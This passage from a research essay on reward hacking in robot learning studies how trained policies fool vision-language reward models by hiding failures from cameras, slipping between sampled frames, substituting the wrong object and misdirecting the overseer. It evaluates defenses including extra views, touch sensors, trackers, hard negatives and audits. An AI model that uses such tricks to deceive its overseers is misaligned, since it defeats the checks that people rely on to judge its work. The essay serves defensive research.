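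The reply is more useful once an engineer has chosen a particular task, camera and reward model. Those choices fix the context, so there should be regularities to find. Researchers would have to measure these regularities for each overseer, though, because one that holds for human audiences may not hold for a network.

### How the question affects a model

In a vision-language model, "attention" means a set of numerical weights. The model divides an image into patches, and at each layer the weights determine how much each patch or word contributes to the next calculation. The model receives all the patches together, so movement in one part of the scene can't stop it from receiving the others. But the weights also depend on the words of the question, which makes the question loosely similar to a viewer's task of counting passes.

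Shin built a machine version of the gorilla experiment from 12 medical images of the chest. Shin made 48 pictures by pasting a translucent disc or a yellow star onto the left or right lung in each image, then tested four models on every picture with two separate instructions. One was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the other was to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial.

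While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned either object. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star about half the time, and Sonnet mentioned the disc 70% of the time. Under the open instruction, each of the four models mentioned the disc between 67% and 96% of the time and the star between 79% and 96% of the time. A later check found duplicated scenes and two pictures that were not chest X-rays, but excluding them did not change the direction of any comparison.

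The models may have detected the disc but left it out because nobody had asked about it. A second experiment by Shin suggests that this explains much of the gap. It used 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and another, potentially life-threatening finding. The same four models almost always reported the other finding when told to list everything significant. When told to work up the nodule in detail, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report *only* the nodule, no model ever mentioned the other finding. The models had no images to misperceive in these cases, so the simplest explanation is that they followed their instructions.

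Shin answers that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. The causes are comparable, but the failures may still differ. Someone who misses the gorilla is unaware of it, whereas a model might identify the disc correctly if asked about it next. Asking that question would show whether the model failed to detect the disc or only left it out of its first answer.

The gap also varied across all seven models in the study, from minimal to complete, and one leading model kept reporting safety-critical findings. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its zeros are weak evidence about current models.

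A reward model that returns only a grade cannot report anything unexpected. This can produce a false positive if the question leaves out part of the task. For example, a model asked only whether the drawer is closed could give full marks while the cup lies on the floor in front of it. But that error would come from a badly written question, as in the nut-assembly task, and not from misdirection by the policy.

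Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tinted Frames* that the form of a question can change how a model uses the picture. They asked for the same information as an open question, a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question. To estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the answer, they combined the attention weights across all the model's layers. At each layer, they gave equal weight to the attention pattern and to information that passes straight through, then multiplied the layers together.

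In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the region containing the relevant object received 19% of this combined attention for open questions. That fell to about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On detailed pictures that required finer searching, the share fell by about half. More of the attention went to background patches with little meaning. Attention patterns for the three question types were similar in the early layers and diverged in the middle ones, where the model combines words with the picture.

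The answers changed as well. Fan and colleagues took questions about everyday photographs, selected those a model had answered correctly in open form, and asked them again in the other two forms. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each failed to keep the right answer on more than 15% of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions about counting and spatial relations were affected most. Selecting questions the models had already got right probably exaggerates the effect, because some of those answers were lucky. But the researchers also adjusted the attention weights directly, and concluded that the shift in attention was the main cause of the errors.

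This could matter for reward models because most of them produce output in a restricted form, such as a grade, a number or a verdict. If the effect carries over, a reward model may give less weight to the cup than the same network would when describing the scene. It may not carry over, because Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models, while engineers train reward models specifically to produce output in that form.

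In both studies, the researchers changed the question but kept the picture the same, whereas a policy in training can change only the picture. The results show that a model's use of a picture can change, but not that anything a robot does would change it.

### What a policy could learn

Misdirection works on people, but a policy may find it hard to learn because it rarely works on everyone. Suppose a cup falls in full view while an arm movement distracts half the raters, about the share who missed the gorilla. If raters give 0.7 when they miss the fall and 0.2 when they notice it, the distracting failure earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.7 for real success. Under the reweighting formula, distraction becomes more likely relative to plain failure, but success eventually displaces it.

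Distraction could still do well for a while. If a policy starts with 0.1% real successes, 5% distracting failures and 94.9% plain failures, distracting failures peak at about 45% of rollouts when 1/β = 14, with successes at 30%. By 1/β = 30, distracting failures have dropped below 3% and nearly all the rest are successes. So a policy could rely on distraction if training stopped early on a hard task. This calculation assumes that the distraction keeps working, but real raters would probably learn to spot a trick they saw repeatedly.

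The forms of misdirection a policy is most likely to learn against people are those that don't require knowing what the audience is thinking. Examples are going through the motions of a placement with an empty gripper and leaving a plausible object where the right one should be. A half-trained policy might do either anyway. Jokes, false explanations and well-timed glances do require that knowledge, and a robot arm has no obvious way to discover them by chance.

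When the overseer is a model, there is little evidence that a robot's behaviour can misdirect it, but a policy could easily learn such a trick if one existed. If the model always gives the same score to the same video, a movement that misleads it once should mislead it again in a similar rollout, and the policy would collect the full reward each time.

Written text is the most plausible distractor, given that written numbers misled an image scorer. A robot arm can't add captions to its own video, but it could turn a printed label towards the camera. Familiar sequences of movement might also work, because models tend to assume that events took their usual course. Gaze and humour should have no effect on a model unless it has learned human reactions to them from its training data.

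Misdirection has the least evidence of the four kinds of visual deception. The 2017 gripper is a reported case of hiding, and the drawer experiments measured wrong-object failures directly. For timing, the gaps between frames are a known weakness and are easy to calculate. The nearest case of misdirection is the written numbers, which came from an image generator, not a robot.

Distraction is also harder to demonstrate. Researchers would need to show that the failure was visible, that the overseer would have caught it without the distraction, and that training made the distraction more common. They could test the second point in a simulator by rendering a rollout again without the suspected distractor, much as the lighter experiment used a video without the lighter's fall. A drop in the score would show that the distractor had kept the failure from lowering it.

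## Designs that make visual deception harder

An engineer can give the overseer more evidence or change how the overseer scores the evidence it already has. More evidence should help most against hiding and timing, because there the overseer's input lacks whatever would reveal the failure. It should help less against substitution and misdirection, where the evidence is often already in the video. Most measurements so far come from recorded videos or ordinary training, and few from policies that had a chance to exploit the new design.

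### More views of the scene

With one camera view, the reward model in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) was 83.9% accurate at judging whether a robot had completed a task. Adding more views raised its accuracy to 92.8%, removing more than half of its errors. According to the paper, this is because another view can still show whether the task is complete when something blocks the first. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) reports a smaller benefit. On three real cup tasks, averaging a model's scores from two cameras raised the rank correlation between predicted and labelled progress from about 0.85 to 0.87. The recordings were demonstrations of the task, so they probably contained few hidden failures for a second camera to reveal.

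How the engineer combines scores from different cameras matters. *RMTL* (2026) describes six fixed cameras whose scores for the same moment differ substantially, and uses their average as the reward. *Grounded World Model* (2026) reports that averaging two views corrected the weaker view's mistakes and kept the stronger view's correct choices, though the task was to choose between planned movements.

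Averaging scores across cameras still gives a policy some reason to hide failures. If a failure scores 0.7 from five cameras and 0.2 from the sixth, which shows the cup on the floor, the average is still 0.62. Using the lowest score would fix this, but it would also penalize real successes that one of the cameras can't show. If the scorer could report "not visible" for each camera, a better rule would be to use the lowest score among the views that show the outcome.

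With two cameras, a policy has to block both to hide an object. If a half-trained gripper blocks each camera independently in 10% of rollouts, it blocks both in only 1%. But a closed drawer blocks every outside camera, so adding more around the table won't show whether the cup is inside.

Moving the camera between rollouts should also make hiding harder to learn. Suppose the engineer picks one of four camera positions at random, and a gripper position hides the failure from only one of them. If apparent success scores 0.7 and visible failure scores 0.2, that behaviour averages about 0.33. This works only if the policy can't tell where the camera is. Schroeder and colleagues trained policies that received images from an external camera, and a policy like that could learn a separate hiding place for each view. Scoring from a camera whose images the policy never receives would be safer. The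 drawback is that unfamiliar angles may lower the scores of real successes.

A depth camera measures the distance to every visible surface. In the earlier example of a gripper 20 cm in front of an object, it would record 80 cm for the fingers and 100 cm for any part of the object they don't cover. It can't measure anything behind the fingers, so a gripper that covers the whole object could still hide a failure. Robometer, RoboReward and SOLE-R1 all score ordinary colour video, so the benefit of depth here is a prediction from geometry.

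### Touch and force

A sensor on the fingertip can detect whether the gripper is holding anything, even when the camera's view is blocked. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that uses touch readings instead of video. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers measures how its surface deforms, and a network estimates progress from 16 pairs of readings spread over the attempt so far. For each simulated task, they trained the network on 200 successful and 800 failed attempts. The training target rises steadily to 1 during a success and stays at 0 during a failure.

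Adding this score to the task's existing reward raised the success rate from 34% to 56% for threading a simulated nut and from 37% to 97% for picking up a real cube. In the simulations, the existing reward already covered reaching, lifting and placing. The gains show that touch helps a robot learn, but not that it stops a policy from faking a grasp.

Touch sensing should still be a good defence against an empty gripper, because hovering in front of an object produces no pressure, but it is probably a poor one against substitution. A model trained on placing boxes also helped a robot learn to place cans, which suggests that the score depends little on what the gripper holds. Wu and colleagues rescale each sequence by its largest reading, so the model learns from the pattern of contact rather than the amount of force. A policy might therefore earn some reward by pressing the gripper's fingers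 against the table in the right pattern.

Force sensing has reduced a different kind of shortcut. In a simulated pushing task in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), policies trained without force or touch sensors shoved the object hard or rolled it to the target. This was poor technique rather than a false positive, since the object did reach the target. The paper reports that a touch reward greatly reduced both behaviors, but gives no rate.

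Touch sensors add hardware and maintenance. According to *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), readings from low-cost touch pads shift when someone replaces a pad. In its experiments, policies with touch but no wrist camera succeeded more often than policies with a wrist camera but no touch on all three contact-heavy tasks, although the difference was significant on only two. The touch readings went to the policy, not to a reward model.

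Tian and colleagues question whether reward models fail mainly because they lack signals such as touch and sound, since people judged the same videos accurately without them. This argument works well for failures visible in the video, but not for hidden ones, because the 2017 gripper fooled people too.

### Catching brief events

Sampling frames more densely is the most direct remedy for tricks that depend on timing. In the 12-second rollout example, 31 evenly spaced frames guarantee that at least one shows a 0.4-second slip. Random sampling is much less efficient, since 32 independently chosen frames would still miss the slip about a third of the time.

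An engineer who can use only a few frames could take one every 1.5 seconds, starting at a random point in the first 1.5 seconds, and add the last frame to show the outcome. A slip would still fall between frames about 73% of the time, but a policy could no longer learn which moments the frames would miss.

Showing a model more frames uses more tokens and doesn't always improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested two open models on generated cup games, generated card games and real cup games, using larger images and 16 frames per second. The input for a real game grew from about 12,000 tokens to 34,000, and accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. Neither model could follow identical objects in the first place, so the result may not apply to a scorer that only has to notice a single slip.

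Slowed replay should help human raters see fast movements, such as a cup slipping out of the gripper. It probably wouldn't help much with hiding, for the same reason that repeated viewing didn't. It could make slow changes, such as a cup creeping off a tray, harder to notice. Those might be easier to spot in speeded-up video, so raters may need both slowed and speeded-up replay. Watching 5,040 twelve-second rollouts takes about 17 hours at normal speed and 67 hours at quarter speed, so slow replay is more practical for a sample of high-scoring attempts.

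### Keeping track of which object is which

A tracking program can follow several identical cups but can't work out which one an instruction refers to. A vision-language model can often work that out, but only from frames that show the evidence. Yang and colleagues combine the two in a method called Track, Then Bind, which needs no extra training:

1. The vision-language model reads the question and lists the objects to follow, such as three cups.
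2. It draws a box around each object, and the tracker SAM2.1 gives each one a number and follows it through the video.
3. The method looks for a moment when the target was identifiable, such as when a cup covers the ball.
4. The model answers one question about that moment: which numbered cup is the ball under?
5. The program writes down where each numbered cup ended up, and the model answers the original question from this text alone.

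The last two steps are essential. When a model with 8 billion parameters was asked where the ball was at the end, instead of just after the cup covered it, its accuracy on generated cup games fell from 100% to 28%. When it was given the video alongside the tracker's text, accuracy fell to 38%, because the model went back to tracking the shuffle itself.

| Model | Generated cup games, direct | With tracking | Real cup games, direct | With tracking |
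|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 100% | 33.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 100% | 35.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 71.0% |

On real games, tracking helped the weaker models and made the stronger ones worse. Most of GPT-6.1's errors with tracking came from the track it had matched to the target. The tracker also makes mistakes in real videos when hands cross in front of identical cups. In one video, two tracks ended up on the same cup, so another cup had no track and the count from the left was wrong. A robot could cause the same error by passing its gripper in front of two cups, and training would reinforce the movement if it raised the score.

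A tracker is therefore a sensible addition to a scorer that can't follow objects by itself, but a strong reasoning model may do better alone. On another set of questions, such as how often an object disappears, the tracker's timeline of when each object was visible raised even GPT-6.1's accuracy from 52.5% to 57.7%, so the tracker might help such a model notice a slip.

The method makes between 11 and 19 model calls per question, or roughly 55,000 to 96,000 for the 5,040 rollouts of one training run. If the engineer controls the objects, a printed tag on each cup would require much less compute, provided the robot can't turn the tags out of view.

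### Asking more than one question

To guard against misdirection, an overseer could answer both the scoring question and an open question, such as "What happened, and was anything unexpected?" In Shin's experiments, models reported a disc pasted into a chest image far more often when given an open instruction than when counting ribs. This suggests that an open question would reveal failures the overseer would miss when answering only the scoring question. It requires at least one more model call per rollout, and the engineer needs a rule for turning the description into a lower score. The policy could still exploit anything the overseer misperceives under both questions.

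To test whether written descriptions help, Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 that outputs only the score. Its scores were flatter and noisier, and often changed too little in response to small but critical events, such as fingers closing around an object. Robots learned less from it, mostly because the signal was too weak rather than because they hacked the reward. Written descriptions clearly made the scores more useful, but there is only weak evidence that they made the scorer harder to fool.

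A more exact scoring question can also reduce false positives, but it may cause the scorer to miss more successes. Gumbsch and colleagues used a second vision-language model to rewrite the instruction for a task where a robot picks up and places a can. False positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes that the scorer recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These rates come from clips of the same three demonstrations that the method used to choose the wording, and a policy in training may fail in ways that no demonstration resembles. Some of the rewritten instructions also list details to ignore, such as slight rotation, and a policy could learn to neglect those details.

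Even so, the method helped a real robot arm put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

### Training the scorer on failures

A reward model trained mostly on successes has seen few failures that closely resemble success. The remedy is to add such examples, called hard negatives, to its training data.

Lee and colleagues made their training examples from videos of successful attempts. A vision-language model described each video in detail, and a language model proposed other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with the instruction "place pepper in the shelf". A check then discarded examples with unclear instructions or doubtful grades. The pipeline is too slow to run during training, so the researchers used it once to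 make data for a faster model.

Adding artificial failures to the training data cut the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the full test set from 1.450 grades to 0.845. When only the videos cut short were left out, the error was 1.075. The three versions scored about the same on test videos from RoboArena, which has many real failures and also supplied part of the training data. Artificial failures therefore seem to help mainly with robots and scenes for which real failures are missing.

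Training on relabelled negatives did not stop the larger RoboReward model from rewarding the wrong drawer. When Luo and colleagues gave it the instruction "open the top drawer", it scored rollouts that opened the middle drawer slightly higher (4.91 out of 5) than rollouts that opened the top one (4.83). They recommend adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. Relabelling also can't produce a hidden failure, because every source video shows a robot that really succeeded at something.

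This is one reason Tian and colleagues call for "bad" robot data, meaning real videos of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour that laboratories usually discard. They compared three reward models with human evaluators. On picking and placing, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, they agreed with people only 52% to 62% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

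They then added examples of failure to the prompt of one of these scorers, which uses GPT-5. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt. The researchers had no true scores of that kind, so they sampled ten sets from GPT-5 and kept one that agreed with the human preference. The experiment shows that real failures contain information that text does not, but the researchers did not train a policy against the improved scorer.

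Tian and colleagues argue that with only successful examples, it is extremely hard to estimate how often a reward model accepts failures. That seems right, and it is a reason to collect real failures, despite the effort, rather than measure the model's uncertainty, as some people would prefer. The argument applies even more to tricks, since a model may assign very high confidence to a convincing fake.

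Schroeder and colleagues provide the best evidence on how including failures in a reward model's training data affects policies trained against it. To create failures for their model, SOLE-R1, they inserted random movements into simulated expert demonstrations, after which the robot either stopped or recovered. When they trained a version without these examples, using only expert videos and artificially reversed clips, reward hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to hover near objects, line themselves up with the goal or block the view of the failure.

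Removing the general exercises in spatial reasoning and frame comparison also increased reward hacking. The scorer became more sensitive to camera angle and surface textures, and a partly blocked view could make it register a grasp that had not happened. Both kinds of data seem to protect against hiding, although random movements are unlikely to produce an elaborate trick for the scorer to learn from.

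### Checking a reward before training

Luo and colleagues developed a check that an engineer can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy once on a fixed set of test scenes.
2. Label each rollout by what really happened: a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

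Which rollouts to compare against depends on the task. With three drawers, a policy can replace any outcome with a wrong-object failure, so the comparison is with all rollouts. In the stacking task, the starting policy chooses between two positions, so the comparison is between wrong-object stacks and correct ones.

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, competing rollouts | Flagged? | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
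|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The prediction held in all nine studies, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The check needs 120 to 512 rollouts, a small fraction of a training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the videos instead. On the real arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would flag Robometer there too.

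The same steps should work for hidden failures or slips between frames, if the engineer labels them as separate types. The labels would have to come from ground truth, because a person watching the scorer's video could miss the same failures. The check also can't flag a trick that the starting policy never performs. A trick that occurs in one of every thousand rollouts has only about a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 512. Comparing averages works best when optimization is gentle, because a few very high scores can decide the result when the penalty is weak.

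### Putting unnamed objects back

Luo and colleagues tried two ways of changing the reward when the check flags a reward model. They first subtracted the score that a rollout gets when the instruction names the wrong drawer, but the resulting scores ranked wrong-object failures above successes. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, but 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

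Their re-rendered reward worked much better. After each rollout, a program restores the simulator's saved state for each of Robometer's eight frames. It returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they are, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed, so the rollout no longer looks like progress.

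In the stacking task, three training runs on re-rendered frames ended with no wrong-object stacks, and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, similar to the results with ground truth. On the real arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 attempts, compared with 29 for policies trained on the original scores, and had about as many successes (22 compared with 21). Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not prevent the problem, which confirms that the improvement came from the reset.

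The method requires a simulator that stores the position of every object. An engineer with that access could often write a ground-truth reward instead, but that requires defining success for each task, while re-rendering only requires listing the objects that the instruction names. On a real robot, an image-editing program would have to move the objects back, and a policy might learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

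Re-rendering should also work against substitution among identical cups, since the simulator tracks each one and the wrong cup would reappear on the table. It doesn't help when the named cup has slipped behind the cabinet. It also erases side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the attempt.

### Remedies from work on tampering

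In 2020, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, another remedy for agents that interfere with their own evaluation. An overseer normally evaluates the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the evaluation can raise its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action while the overseer evaluates another, drawn separately from the same policy. A robot that knocked the camera out of position would then distort the score of an unrelated movement, so training would not consistently reinforce the knock.

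This does not prevent sleight of hand, because the behaviour being evaluated would itself look successful. It is also hard to apply to rollouts scored from video, since the overseer would have to judge movements the robot never made.

Measurement tampering detection is more relevant to a hidden failure. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues consider a system with several measurements that normally indicate whether an outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, a detector has to determine whether the outcome occurred or something interfered with the measurements. Their detectors beat simple baselines on most of the text-based tests but fell short of the best possible performance. For a robot, the measurements could come from two cameras and a touch sensor. The detector would still need some evidence that distinguishes success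 from failure, which a perfectly hidden failure may not leave.

An ensemble uses several reward models and gives the policy their average or lowest score as its reward. This helps only when the models make different mistakes, and in the drawer task Robometer and RoboReward make the same one. Averaging their published scores gives 0.78 for wrong-object failures and 0.56 for all rollouts, so the check would flag the pair too.

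Luo and colleagues got better results when they multiplied Robometer's score by that of a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels. Success rose by 15.5 points from their second starting policy, and wrong-object failures fell slightly. But the classifier did just as well alone, so the benefit probably came from the labels rather than from combining two scorers.

A ground-truth audit can catch tricks that nobody would spot on video, because someone opens the drawer after a random sample of high-scoring rollouts and looks for the cup. If a share p of high-scoring rollouts are false positives, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sixty checks have a 95% chance of exposing a trick that makes up 5% of the high scores. If the trick makes up only 1%, that chance falls to 45%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 checks. A policy could still be rewarded for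 rarer tricks, or despite failures the audit doesn't check for, such as a cracked cup.

### Whether a fix lasts

After an audit finds a trick, an engineer can add examples of it to the reward model's training data. The results from the classifier and from SOLE-R1 suggest that this can stop the reward model from rewarding a failure. Neither experiment shows what a policy would find in a second round, after the engineer has corrected the first trick.

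Evidence from other settings suggests that fixes are often incomplete. Denison and colleagues found that retraining a language model not to game easier tasks made it less likely to tamper with its reward, but did not eliminate the tampering. This shows the original behaviour persisting rather than a subtler one replacing it. Yao and colleagues found that adding a keyword check for visual evidence increased hacking, so a new check can be exploited too.

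In the drawer experiments, training on learned rewards may have selected for more convincing failures. One starting policy had never trained on a learned reward, and Robometer scored its wrong-object failures at 0.61 and its successes at 0.64. Another had already trained on scores from RoboReward and Robometer, and its wrong-object failures scored 0.70, higher than its successes at 0.63. Luo and colleagues also used a different drawer layout for the second policy, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

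The reweighting formula can be used to estimate when a subtler trick would take over. Suppose 20% of the starting rollouts are real successes, 9.9% use a known trick and 0.1% use a subtler version. The engineer's fix lowers the known trick's score to that of a plain failure. If the subtler version scores the same as real success, it stays 200 times rarer than real success, and the fix removes almost the whole problem. If it scores 0.9 and real success scores 0.7, it becomes as common as real success when 1/β reaches about 26.

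The policy from which training resumes after a fix also matters. A policy that has already learned the known trick may perform it in 60% of rollouts and the subtler version in 0.6%, with real success at 30%. If training continues from that policy, the subtler version catches up with real success at about 20 instead of 26. Restarting from the original policy after each fix is therefore safer, but it requires another training run.

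Researchers could test whether fixes select for subtler tricks by repeating the cycle of training, auditing and fixing several times, with some policies continuing from the previous round and others starting from scratch. After each round, they would show people videos of the false positives the audit found and ask what went wrong. If fixes do select for subtler tricks, people should be able to explain fewer of the failures each time.
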